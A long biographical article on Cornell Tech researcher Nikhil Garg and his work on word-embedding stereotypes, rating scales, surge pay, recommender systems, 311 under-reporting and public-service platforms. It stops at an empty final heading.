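# Nikhil Garg: career and research, from Stanford to Cornell Tech

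## Education, academic posts, research group and awards

Nikhil Garg is an assistant professor of operations research and information engineering at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. Operations research uses mathematics and data to decide how to allocate limited resources and run systems, for example which street trees a city should inspect first. Market design is the study of rules for matching people, setting prices or providing services, such as the formula behind surge prices or the procedure that assigns pupils to high schools. It also covers how people respond to those rules, which partly determines how well the rules work.

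Garg combines the two subjects with computer science. Much of his research concerns systems that must learn from people's ratings, votes, applications or complaints before they can allocate anything well. He says he believes in getting first-hand practical experience of a domain before researching it, and he works closely with several government agencies.

### Education and posts

Garg earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015. One was a BS in electrical engineering, according to Texas ECE, the university's department of electrical and computer engineering. The other was a BA; UT Austin News' *36 UT Austin Students Receive National Science Foundation Graduate Fellowships* (2015) lists him as a senior in both the engineering school and the College of Liberal Arts. He was one of eight undergraduates among the university's 36 recipients that year. The fellowship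 funds three years of graduate study within a five-year period, and at the time it provided a stipend of $34,000 a year and a further $12,000 a year to the recipient's graduate school.

He used the fellowship to study at Stanford, where he completed an MS and a PhD in 2020. His department was electrical engineering, but his work was already somewhat removed from circuits. He had two doctoral advisers, Ashish Goel and Ramesh Johari, though short biographies often name only Goel. Goel is a professor of management science and engineering who works on the design and analysis of algorithms.

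Garg belonged to two Stanford groups, the Society and Algorithms Lab and the Crowdsourced Democracy Team. There he studied participatory budgeting, among other civic problems. In participatory budgeting, residents vote directly on which local projects a government should fund. Stanford's online platform for such votes has helped run more than 150 elections, each of which may allocate millions of dollars, according to Garg's survey of his own research, *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (2025). His dissertation, *Designing Marketplaces and Civic Engagement Platforms: Learning, Incentives and Pricing*, covered participatory budgeting, rating systems and surge pricing.

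During the 2020 US election cycle, Garg led data science at PredictWise, a company that analyses public opinion. According to The Org's profile *Nikhil Garg*, his title was principal data scientist, and he had worked as a data scientist with several online marketplaces and civic engagement platforms. After his doctorate, he held a postdoctoral position in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and then joined Cornell Tech.

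At Cornell Tech he belongs to the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, which Cornell runs jointly with the Technion in Israel. He also belongs to three Cornell graduate fields: operations research and information engineering, computer science, and information science. Cornell admits and supervises doctoral students through fields rather than departments, so he can advise students in all three.

### A century of stereotypes in word embeddings

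*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, with Garg, then a graduate student, as lead author. This early project had little to do with marketplaces or voting. Londa Schiebinger, a Stanford historian, had contacted James Zou, a biomedical data scientist there, after reading his work on removing bias from machine-learning algorithms. The third senior member of the team was Dan Jurafsky, a professor of linguistics and computer science.

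A word embedding assigns every word a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a many-dimensional space. An algorithm learns these positions from a large body of text, and words with related meanings end up close together. For example, the vector for "France" is near those for "Austria" and "Italy". Directions also carry meaning, so the step from "England" to "London" is parallel to the one from "France" to "Paris".

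Embeddings also reflect the prejudices of the text they are trained on. In earlier research, "honorable" was closer to "man" than to "woman". Computer scientists had mostly treated this as a defect to remove, but Garg and his co-authors used it as evidence. If an embedding trained on prose from the 1910s contains that decade's associations, then a series of embeddings, one per decade, should show how those associations changed.

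For the historical series, they used nine existing embeddings, each trained on one decade of American English from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For the present day, they used a standard embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They also trained their own embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

The bias measure takes a few lines of arithmetic. Average the vectors of words that stand for women ("she", "female") to get one point, and do the same for men. Then choose a list *M* of words with no gender of their own, such as occupations, and compare each word's distance to the two points:

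bias = Σ ( ‖v_m − v_men‖ − ‖v_m − v_women‖ ), summed over every word m in M

A positive score means the words lie nearer to the women's point, and a negative score means they lie nearer to the men's. As a hypothetical example, if "nurse" lay 1.1 units from the men's point and 0.9 from the women's, its score would be +0.2. Ethnic groups have no pronouns of their own, so a list of 20 common surnames represents each group.

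Garg and colleagues spend much of the paper checking such scores against evidence from outside the text, mainly the US Census. For each occupation, they compared the Google News score with the percentage of women minus the percentage of men in that job, and found r² = 0.499. The gender balance of the jobs therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The fit is looser in the historical embeddings, where r² falls as low as 0.123, though it is statistically significant in every decade. A single model for all the decades did nearly as well as one with a separate term for each (0.236 against 0.298). This matters for the historical argument because it suggests that a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in a job in every decade.

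Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues changed one finding before publication. In their 2017 preprint of the same title, they reported that jobs with equal numbers of men and women were roughly neutral in each decade. In the published analysis, which expresses the census figures differently, even these jobs are consistently closer to the words for men.

The embedding's training text carries some gender stereotype beyond the facts of who does which job. The paper's best evidence comes from online workers, who rated how strongly each occupation is stereotypically male or female. Their ratings predicted the embedding scores better than the census did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452 on the same occupations. Where a score differed from what employment alone would predict, the human ratings tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.811.

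Garg and his co-authors then studied adjectives. The associations of adjectives with women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two consecutive decades. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women from the 1960s on. At the measured rate, they would have become equally associated with women and men a little after 2020. Words about physical appearance showed no significant change.

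The results for ethnicity are more dramatic. In 1910 the adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and by 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". "The starkness of the change in stereotypes stood out to me," Garg told Stanford News (2018).

The adjective findings are less well supported than the occupational ones. The scores correlate with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated 230 adjectives as masculine or feminine, but the r² may be as low as 0.095. For Asian Americans, even the occupational check is weak, with an r² of 0.065. The method could not cover Black Americans because the surname lists for Black and White Americans were almost identical. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that published prose from 1910 may also be a poor guide to what most people then thought, and they describe the historical part as exploratory.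 The timing of the 1970s shift is consistent with the influence of the women's movement but doesn't prove that the movement caused it.

Other researchers have since used embeddings to measure stereotypes in quite different material. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of gender bias in 1,255 books from 34 countries, uses embeddings alongside counts of how often gendered words and occupations appear in the same sentence.

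### Research group and collaborators

Garg describes his group's work as "Full Stack, Public Interest AI", meaning that its members design, build, deploy and evaluate systems. Its partners include the New York City parks and education departments and the New York Public Library. Other members do mathematical work, including research on algorithmic monoculture, the tendency of many decision-makers to rely on the same or similar algorithms.

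Zhi Liu defended his PhD under Garg in June 2025. Vince Bartle, another of Garg's PhD students, led two papers that won a best paper award and recognitions for impact and for diversity at the 2025 CSCW conference, a leading venue for research on how people work together through computers.

In one of the group's deployments, a PhD student of Garg's built a platform to help hospitals in Hawaii find nursing-home places for patients ready to leave. The state has more than 1,000 such homes, many of them run by one person in their own house. The platform texts the homes about free places and preferences, then sends the answers to about ten hospital social workers. The group has also released Paper Skygest, a feed on the social network Bluesky that shows users posts about research papers from the accounts they follow.

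Some students have a second adviser. Erica Chiang, a computer science PhD candidate at Cornell Tech, works with both Garg and Emma Pierson. She studies disparities in settings such as education and healthcare, and how people discover their own preferences. She also co-organised a workshop on what happens behind the scenes when researchers deploy their work, planned for the 2026 EC conference on economics and computation in Rome.

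Garg's main service to the wider field has been through the conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), where he was programme co-chair in 2025. The conference grew out of Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research community that applied the theory of auctions, matching and voting to problems of poverty and access.

### Awards and funding

Garg's dissertation won two prizes in 2020, from two different disciplines. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave him first place in its George B. Dantzig Dissertation Award, according to its *Virtually the best* (2020). The award, named after the mathematician known as the father of linear programming, goes to the best dissertation in operations research and the management sciences that is "innovative and relevant to practice". INFORMS created it partly to connect doctoral students with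 practitioners. Garg's student Liu was a finalist in 2025, according to the list of past winners on INFORMS's *George B. Dantzig Dissertation Award* page.

The other prize was an honourable mention for the 2020 *Doctoral Dissertation Award* from SIGecom, an association of researchers in economics and computation. SIGecom's award page lists Manolis Zampetakis of MIT as the winner and Yuan Deng of Duke as the other honourable mention. Garg's citation says that his work "combines elegant theoretical modelling with impressive experimental and empirical analysis" and praises his engagement with real platforms, qualities that the other jury evidently valued too.

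Since joining the faculty he has won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's main grant for early-career academics, which supports plans that combine research and teaching. *Forbes* named him to its 30 Under 30 list for science while he was at Cornell Tech. According to Texas ECE, the magazine chose him for his work on fairer economic and social systems, and his topics include gerrymandering, surge pricing and polarisation on Twitter.

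Amazon has funded him twice under the heading of responsible AI. Amazon Science lists a 2023 award for "Recommendation systems in high-stakes settings" and a 2024 award for "Market Design for Responsible Multi-agent LLMs". The second title refers to applying the theory of markets to settings where several large language models (LLMs) interact. These are AI models trained on large amounts of text that can produce and evaluate language.

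Garg is also a William T. Grant Scholar, part of a programme that funds early-career researchers and provides them with mentors. His project concerns New York City's high school match, the algorithm that assigns pupils to schools. The William T. Grant Foundation's grant page, *Building and Evaluating Computational and Policy Interventions for the NYC High School Match*, lists Sarah Cohodes of the University of Michigan and the MIT economist Parag Pathak as his mentors. Cohodes advises him on evaluating the effect of giving families better information, and Pathak advises him on working with the city's schools on the design of choice systems. Other supporters of his research include the Sloan Foundation, NASA, Google, Meta and Cornell Tech's Urban Tech Hub.

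## Learning what people want from ratings, votes and clicks

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want or think from their ratings, votes, rankings or behaviour. How a question is asked limits what the answers can reveal. If a ballot lets each voter mark only one project, no counting method can recover the voters' second choices. Similarly, ratings can't distinguish an excellent worker from an adequate one if nearly every customer gives five stars.

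Much of Garg's dissertation is about how to choose the questions that raters and voters are asked. He and his co-authors compared rating and ballot designs by how quickly they lead to the right ranking, since a platform or a city can collect only so many answers. His later work deals with a similar limit in recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which items to show each user. A system that summarises each person too crudely cannot represent some combinations of tastes, however much data it collects.

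### Rating scales in an online labour market

Most sellers on large online platforms have near-perfect scores. Almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged 4.5 stars or more in a 2015 analysis, and an Uber driver with an average of 4.6 was at risk of removal from the app. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) studied how to counter this rating inflation. Buyers may fear retaliation for a low rating or feel awkward about giving one. Over time, five stars has also come to mean little more than that nothing went wrong.

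Garg and Johari's proposed remedy was to use rating scales with specific verbal labels, weighted towards the positive end. They expected more informative answers because people are reluctant to feel dishonest. A client can comfortably give a mediocre freelancer five stars because everyone does, but would find it harder to call the same freelancer the best they have ever hired.

They tested the idea in a randomised trial, which ran for 90 days in summer 2018 on a large online labour market. Clients there hire freelancers for work such as software development and translation. The platform added an optional question to the private feedback form that clients complete after a job. Each client saw one of six versions of the question, or no extra question in the control group. The analysis covers about 65,700 clients. Four of the versions differed as follows:

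| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Mean (answers scored 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in numbers | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | Terrible | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with expectations | Much worse than I expected | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |
| Comparison with other freelancers | Worst Freelancer I've Hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |

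Each verbal scale offered two negative answers, one neutral and three positive, so clients could be kind and still distinguish good from exceptional. Clients gave the highest possible rating 80.6% of the time on the numeric scale, but at most 35.8% of the time on any verbal scale. The numeric question was also new and had the same wording as the adjective question, so novelty doesn't explain the difference.

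The other two versions modified the comparison with other freelancers. One added a note that clients' answers would not affect the freelancer's score, which made almost no difference. The other listed the answers in random order. Clients tended to pick whichever came first, and the mean fell to 3.46.

Lower ratings are useful only if they carry more information. Garg and Johari tested this by looking at rehiring, assuming that satisfied clients come back. Freelancers who got the top number were 1.18 times as likely as average to work for the same client again during the trial, compared with 1.56 times for those the client had called the best they had hired. Clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5 on the numeric scale, so in practice it worked as a pass or fail. With the verbal labels, the rehire rate fell more gradually from one answer to the next.

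The verbal ratings also showed no discernible inflation over the 90 days. When the same platform launched a new numeric scale in 2007, the average rose from about 3.8 stars to 4.1 in three months. But the trial was short, and the platform didn't use the new answers for search or matching. Garg and Johari expect some inflation once the answers affect freelancers' prospects and freelancers start asking clients for high marks.

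### How quickly a scale separates good workers from bad

The trial showed that labels matter, but a platform still needs a way to choose among them. Garg and Johari built a simple model to help with this choice. In the model, each worker has a fixed quality, each answer on the scale earns a score, and the platform ranks workers by their average score. Better workers are assumed to be more likely to receive better answers. Given enough ratings, any such scale puts the workers in the right order, so the scales differ only in how quickly they do this.

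The ranking error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−rk), where k is the number of ratings per worker (if all workers receive ratings at the same pace) and r is the scale's learning rate. The learning rate depends on the two neighbouring quality levels that are hardest to tell apart.

A hypothetical scale with only two answers shows what makes r large. Suppose a good worker gets the top answer with probability p and a mediocre one with probability q. The chance of ranking the two in the wrong order after k ratings each then shrinks roughly as

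[ √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)) ]^(2k)

If clients give the top answer to 90% of good workers and 80% of mediocre ones, this expression equals 0.98^k, and bringing it down to 1% takes about 228 ratings per worker. If the figures are 50% and 20%, it equals 0.90^k, and about 44 ratings are enough. A harsher scale is not better in itself, because a label can't help tell workers apart if nobody receives it or everybody does.

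A platform can apply the method by trying several scales, estimating how often workers of each quality receive each answer, and calculating r. It can then adjust the score assigned to each answer, since the second-best answer doesn't have to be worth exactly 4 out of 5. When Garg and Johari did this with the trial data, every verbal scale had a higher learning rate than the numeric one. Adjusting the scores helped much less than changing the labels. In a simulated market of 500 sellers, the numeric scale was also much slower to produce the right ranking.

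The evidence for verbal scales over numbers is strong, but the trial provides less evidence about which verbal scale is best. Garg and Johari estimated each freelancer's quality by averaging the ratings from clients in the other groups, and often had only about three ratings to average. The estimates were so noisy that two versions with the same answer choices and nearly identical responses had different learning rates. Not every platform needs a full ranking, either. A ride-hailing company may only want to identify bad drivers, and asking passengers to compare each driver with the average could put needless pressure on the others.

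### Ballots and driver pay

Cities that use participatory budgeting face the same problem of speed. They often use approval ballots, on which each voter ticks a fixed number of favourite projects, and Garg studied how large that number should be with Goel's Crowdsourced Democracy Team. In *Who is in Your Top Three?*, Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019) used elections in which voters had ranked their favourites to work out how the same people would have filled in a simpler ballot. In simulations of Boston's 2016 vote on eight projects, a ballot with one tick identified the eventual winner after 400 votes 80% of the time, and a ballot with two ticks did so 99.9% of the time. Many voters had ranked the winner second or third, while the runner-up was often outside their top three. In the elections the team helped to run, voters typically had four or five ticks, even when the city might fund six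 to ten projects. Garg and colleagues recommend more ticks than winners when the winners are few, for example about six ticks to choose four projects from more than ten. This is a rough guide, since the numbers of projects and winners explain only 27% of the variation in the best ballot. The method also assumes that all the ballots would eventually produce the same winners, which was only approximately true in the data, and it doesn't account for the extra effort voters need to fill in a more demanding ballot.

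Surge pay also has to account for how people respond, because drivers can refuse trips. Ride-hailing companies traditionally multiplied a driver's normal fare when demand was high. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, showed that this can make short trips worth refusing. Suppose the normal fare is $1 a minute and a surge doubles it, so a five-minute trip pays $10 and a 40-minute trip pays $80. If the surge is about to end, a driver who takes the short trip gets double pay for five minutes and may then return to normal fares, while a driver who waits for the long trip gets double pay for all 40 minutes. If the surge instead added $12 to each normal fare, the trips would pay $17 and $52, and the driver would get the same bonus for either one. An added sum can overcorrect and make longer trips worth refusing, and multiplication may work better when a surge lasts all day. But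 for the brief surges common in practice, adding a sum gave drivers a reason to accept every trip under a wider range of conditions. Garg and Nazerzadeh also recalculated the pay for 503,383 trips on RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas, keeping the total paid at each surge level the same. At high surge levels, the added sum raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour. This simulation assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under the new system. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and the theory informed Uber's switch from multiplied to added surge pay.

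### Recommender systems and unusual combinations of taste

Recommender systems usually learn from past ratings or clicks. One common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who have agreed before will agree again. If two people like the same film and one also likes a second film, the system predicts that the other person will like it too. It makes the same inference about dislikes, which works poorly for people with unusual combinations of interests. Garg studied this problem with Wenshuo Guo, Karl Krauth and Michael Jordan, all at Berkeley.

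In the standard version, the system learns one vector for each user and one for each item. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, then recommends the K items with the highest predictions. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) defined a property called joint accessibility in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. A system has this property if, for every set of K items, there is some possible user vector for which it would recommend exactly that set. If no such vector exists for a set, no user can receive that set, whatever their rating history.

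The simplest failure occurs when each vector is a single number. Suppose three films sit at 1, 0 and −1 on a line, and each film's score is its position multiplied by the user's number, u. The scores are then u, 0 and −u. The top two films are those at 1 and 0 if u is positive, and those at −1 and 0 if u is negative. If u is zero, all three tie. The two outer films can therefore never be the clear top two, even for a user who loves both.

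In general, a set of K items is accessible only if the sum of its vectors is a corner of the smallest shape without dents that contains the sums for all possible sets of K items. In the example, the three pairs of films have sums of 1, 0 and −1. The outer pair's sum of 0 lies between the other two, so that pair is inaccessible. With longer vectors, some pairs can still be inaccessible even if every item on its own could be somebody's first recommendation.

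Guo and colleagues looked for the effect in a public dataset of about nine million film ratings from the website MovieLens. They took the 400 most popular films and found each user's top two recommendations. Only 8.1% of the 79,800 possible pairs appeared together for any of the roughly 70,000 users. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Some of this may reflect what people really like, since nobody knows the users' true preferences.

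A simulation avoids that difficulty because the researchers set the preferences themselves. They made a fifth of the users a minority who liked one topic that nobody else liked and one topic popular with the majority. If these users' recommendations had been based on their true tastes, about 45% would have come from the minority topic. Instead, over 99% did, and no minority user ever received one item from each topic. The "stereotyping" in the paper's title refers to the system treating an interest in minority culture as a lack of interest in everything else. But the researchers designed the simulation to expose this problem, so it can't show how common such cases are.

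The proposed fix is to give each user several vectors and score each item by the highest score any of those vectors gives it. In the three-film example, a user with the numbers 1 and −1 has a score of 1 for both outer films and 0 for the middle film, so the outer films rank first. If each user has at least K vectors and every item is accessible on its own, every set of K items is also accessible.

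This guarantee requires as many vectors per user as there are places in the list. A list of ten recommendations would need ten vectors per user, with ten times as many numbers to estimate from the same ratings. Guo and colleagues did not train such a system or measure its accuracy, but they cite earlier researchers who trained one and found that it captured multiple interests better. Longer single vectors may also help. With 64 numbers per vector, a user vector existed for most pairs in the simulation, but the standard training method did not find it.

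### Paper Skygest

Garg has since written about other trade-offs in recommendation. He worked with Kenny Peng, Manish Raghavan, Emma Pierson and Jon Kleinberg on accuracy and diversity, and with Sophie Greenwood and Sudalakshmee Chiniah on fairness to users and to the items a system recommends. He and Greenwood also built a recommender that people use every day, the Bluesky feed Paper Skygest, which shows posts about research papers.

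Bluesky lets anyone run a feed. When a user opens one, the app sends the user's identifier to the feed's server, which returns a list of posts in whatever order the feed's owner has chosen. Paper Skygest's server monitors the public stream of new posts and keeps those that link to a journal or preprint site or contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. For each user, it collects the ten most recent of these posts from each account the user follows and shows the newest first. It relies on the preference users have already expressed by choosing whom to follow, and doesn't try to predict which papers they will like.

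The feed opened to the public on 10 March 2025 and spread by word of mouth, without advertising. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, report an average of 1,029 users a day up to 17 September 2025, with the daily average rising from 889 in April to 1,147 in August. They counted about 1.5 million sessions in that period, or 1.07 million excluding accounts that opened the feed more than 20,000 times. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Bluesky sometimes loads the feed before anyone looks at it. About half the users hardly returned after their first week, but an average of 810 people a week used the feed on at least five days.

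Greenwood and Garg also studied how the feed might affect what people read. They compared the likes of 796 users, all already active on Bluesky, in the week before and the week after they first opened the feed. On average, users liked 0.56 more posts about papers in the second week, and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. A general increase in activity would have raised likes of all kinds, so it would not by itself explain the higher share.

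The comparison doesn't rule out self-selection. People chose when to start using Paper Skygest, and some may have started because they had just decided to follow research more closely, in which case their likes might have shifted even without the feed. The comparison also can't show how the feed would affect people who have no interest in it, and academics on Bluesky may differ from those on other networks.

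The finding about position has a similar problem. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first in their feed as one that never rose above fifth place. The feed is chronological, so the algorithm did not put the most appealing posts at the top. But people may open the feed just after a friend has posted about a paper, intending to like that post.

Random assignment would help with both problems, and it is the main reason Greenwood and Garg value running their own feed. Researchers who want to experiment on a large social network usually need the company's cooperation, which is rare and limits them to experiments that suit the company. Browser extensions don't require that cooperation, but they can often only reorder posts the platform has already selected. Laboratory studies need recruits, who are often paid. On Bluesky, researchers can choose from every public post and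 give different users different algorithms without asking the company.

They still have to attract users and get their consent. Greenwood and Garg had a prototype in less than two days, but a version that could serve many people took several months. Cornell's ethics board approved the research. Several months after launch, the team added an explanation of the research that users see on their first five visits. Anyone can withdraw their data and keep using the feed. By November 2025, the researchers had begun giving a random subset of users a version that includes reposts and quoted posts.

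## Unequal participation in public services

Many public services rely on residents to report problems, rank schools or vote, and some groups do this much more than others. Garg calls this heterogeneous participation.

Unequal participation matters a great deal in 311 systems, the phone lines and apps that residents of American cities use to report potholes, fallen trees and other non-emergency problems. New York's system receives over three million requests a year. A city that acts on these reports learns of fewer problems where people report less, so it sends fewer crews there. But a neighbourhood with few reports of fallen trees may have few fallen trees, or many that nobody has reported.

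In a hypothetical city, reports about any one fallen tree arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a day in one neighbourhood and 0.1 a day in a second. The average wait for a first report is one divided by the rate, which gives 5 days and 10 days. If every tree lies for 10 days, the chance that nobody ever reports it is e^(−rate × 10), or about 14% in the first neighbourhood and 37% in the second. With 100 fallen trees in the first and 137 in the second, the city would expect reports of 86 or 87 trees in each, so the two would look the same to it although the second has over a third more fallen trees.

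### Estimating under-reporting from repeat reports

Some earlier researchers assumed that problems were equally common everywhere. Others looked for an outside measure of true conditions. In *Bias in smart city governance* (2021), Constantine Kontokosta and Boyeong Hong compared complaints in Kansas City, Missouri, with the city's own assessments of its streets. They found that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report street problems, despite greater need. But few cities have such a measure for every kind of problem in every neighbourhood.

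Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, showed how to manage without one. Uma Bhandaram worked at New York's parks department, which looks after the city's street trees. Their method relies on repeat reports, which cities often log. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it exists, and the pace of further reports shows how readily people there report such things. In its simplest form, the estimate is

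reporting rate = total repeat reports ÷ total days of observation

Suppose the city observes three trees for 10, 20 and 10 days after their first reports, and receives 3, 4 and 1 further reports. That is 8 reports in 40 days, a rate of 0.2 a day, so the average delay before a first report should be about 5 days.

The counting window opens just after the first report. Every incident in the data has at least one report, so counting the first would make reporting look faster than it is. The window closes when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after 100 days in the main analysis. The closing time can depend on reports that have already arrived, so the method still works if three calls bring an inspector sooner than one, but it must not depend on later reports. For example, a window that always closed just before the second report would contain no repeats, whatever the true rate.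 A window of the same length for every incident would also be valid, but it would have to be shorter than a day because inspectors reach some trees that quickly, and this would discard most of the data.

The method assumes that people report an incident independently and at a steady rate, so that the pace after the first report matches the pace before it. This is plausible for a fallen tree that strangers walk past separately, but much less so for bed bugs in a block of flats, where the people affected talk to each other. The estimate would be too low if neighbours stopped calling because they assumed someone else already had.

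Most incidents receive no second report, which the simple model doesn't predict well. Liu and colleagues therefore allow for a class of incidents that can never receive one, perhaps because an official has marked the spot as already reported. In New York, the model places about 66% of incidents in this class. Repeat reports can't be used to estimate how long those incidents went unreported, so the estimated delays in days depend heavily on this assumption. The comparisons between neighbourhoods depend on it less, since they are similar in a model without it.

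### Results in New York and Chicago

The New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The parks department links repeat reports only for the 63% of requests that it inspects. After removing the others, along with repeat calls from the same person, Liu and colleagues had 81,638 incidents. They compared areas while accounting for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and the risk that an inspector had assigned to it. For a tree of average size, the model implies these average delays before a first report:

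| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People report dangerous trees fastest, which suggests that the method measures something real. The reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was about three times the rate in Queens. Rates were also higher in areas with more white residents, higher incomes or more college graduates, and lower in areas with more Black residents. Each association is modest. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of white residents went with a reporting rate about 6% higher. The share of residents in poverty showed no clear association. The results don't show why people in some areas report less.

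Simple counts would have given a different picture. Areas with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree.

The Chicago data cover 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments between March 2019 and July 2022. Reporting rates again varied widely between neighbourhoods, and open fire hydrants had the highest rate of any problem. Population density and the share of Black residents had associations in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

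Liu and colleagues used Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, to check the model's estimated delays. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Because the storm's arrival gave a rough time for the damage, the researchers could compare actual delays over the next ten days with the model's predictions. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20, so the model predicts the average delay for similar incidents much better than the delay for a particular tree.

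After a problem is reported, the city still has to inspect and repair it. For the highest-risk incidents, the median time from the start of a problem to its repair was no more than 2 days in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens. The Bronx had fast reporting but slow repairs. If the department cut inspection and repair times to a day each in Staten Island, the Bronx and Queens, those boroughs would have total delays similar to Brooklyn's. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting.

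Liu and colleagues proposed three changes. The department could rank similar incidents by when they probably began, put more resources into neighbourhoods with slow reporting, or send inspectors there without waiting for a call. These options were under consideration at the time, and the paper doesn't measure their effects. Garg's group has also built a data dashboard and a tree-planting scheduler and handed them over to the department.

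Using repeat reports is one of the group's several approaches to under-reporting. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2024), Gabriel Agostini, Pierson and Garg used the fact that events such as floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together. If an area has no reports but residents of most surrounding areas report flooding, it has probably flooded too. Other projects combine residents' reports with scheduled inspections, or look for floodwater in images from dashboard cameras.

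### Care homes in Hawaii

Before Bartle built the group's platform for placing hospital patients in Hawaii's care homes, hospital staff relied on a state list of licensed homes. The state updated the list every 105 days on average, and staff said a single placement could take more than 200 calls.

*Faster Information for Effective Long-term Discharge* (Bartle, Dell and Garg, 2023) describes the replacement, a platform that texts 1,047 homes about every three weeks to ask whether they have a free place and which patients they can take. It shows each home its last answer, which the operator can correct or accept by replying "confirm". After a person checks the replies, the platform ranks suitable homes for each patient. Homes that match the fewest waiting patients come first, so that more flexible homes stay available for others. The social workers still decide whom to call.

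Over the first year, 99% of the homes replied at least once. The response rate fell from 64% for the first survey to about 40% for later ones. Free places disappeared quickly. About 55 homes reported one in a typical survey, and only 11 of those confirmed a free place in the next. More of them may still have had one, because the platform treats a home that doesn't reply as full. This spares social workers some wasted calls, but a home with a free place may miss out on a patient because its operator didn't answer a text.

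The final version of the study, *Faster Information for Effective Long-Term Discharge* (2025), covers 14 months and 127 patients. The platform helped place nearly 50 patients in that time, according to the American Technion Society's *New System Eases Patient Discharge Process*, and the hospital kept using it afterwards. Social workers told the team that it had completely replaced the state list for deciding which homes to call. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these patients would have found a place without it, or how much longer they would have waited. Bartle and colleagues disclose that one of them had a financial or other interest in the system.

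Many homes had stated preferences, for example about a patient's sex or weight, that ruled out patients who needed a place. *'Shopping Around'* (2025), by Bartle, Dell and Garg, reports a later 16-week randomised trial with 960 homes, in which the platform asked some of them to reconsider. Of those homes, 9.8% changed a preference, compared with 6.0% of the control group (p = 0.042). The effect is small, and a home that changes its preferences may still not take a patient. Interviews with 22 operators helped to explain this, because whether a home can take a demanding patient depends partly on who already lives there. Bartle's papers on the platform won the three CSCW awards in 2025.

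### High school places and library books

New York assigns pupils to more than 800 high school programmes with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each family submits a ranked list, and each programme ranks its applicants by criteria such as grades, location and a lottery number. The algorithm first considers every pupil for the top programme on their list. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. The algorithm then moves the rejected pupils to their next choices, where they may displace lower-ranked pupils. It stops when no rejected pupil has any choices left. Each matched pupil then has a place at the highest programme on their list that would take them.

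This guarantee covers only the programmes on a pupil's list. A pupil can miss out on a better programme nearby that would have accepted them because they never applied to it. Kenny Peng, Garg and colleagues measured this problem, called undermatching, in a 2025 study. For each pupil, they looked for higher-quality programmes that would have accepted the pupil and were no further away than the actual match. Among the most competitive applicants, the gap in quality was almost twice as large for Black and Hispanic pupils as for Asian and white pupils. This was true whether they measured quality by graduation rates, college enrolment or several other indicators.

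Simple differences in how pupils apply explain much of the gap, and other researchers have found that families differ in which good schools they know about. Some families may have known about the better programme and preferred the one they chose, so the gap doesn't prove that they made mistakes. With support from the William T. Grant Foundation, Garg is studying whether better information would reduce undermatching, and whether schools should change how they rank applicants. His group has also worked with the city to help pupils apply in the 2025 cycle.

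Campos, Bruhn and colleagues (2026), in *Who Chooses and Who Benefits?*, found that most American school choice systems are voluntary and that more advantaged pupils are more likely to take part. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study reports that better information and cheaper travel would bring in only modestly more families, with limited gains in achievement. Requiring every family to submit a list of schools would do much more. New York's families already have to submit one to enrol in a public high school, so the remaining problem there is how well informed families are when they make their lists.

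Garg's group worked with the New York Public Library to study holds, which let readers request a book from any branch and collect it at their own. Readers in richer neighbourhoods used holds more, even after accounting for overall library use. As a result, books flowed out of branches in poorer neighbourhoods. The group designed new rules for which branches should supply the books, so that the library could fill every request without depleting the same branches. It has been working with the library to implement them.

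### When is asking people worth it?

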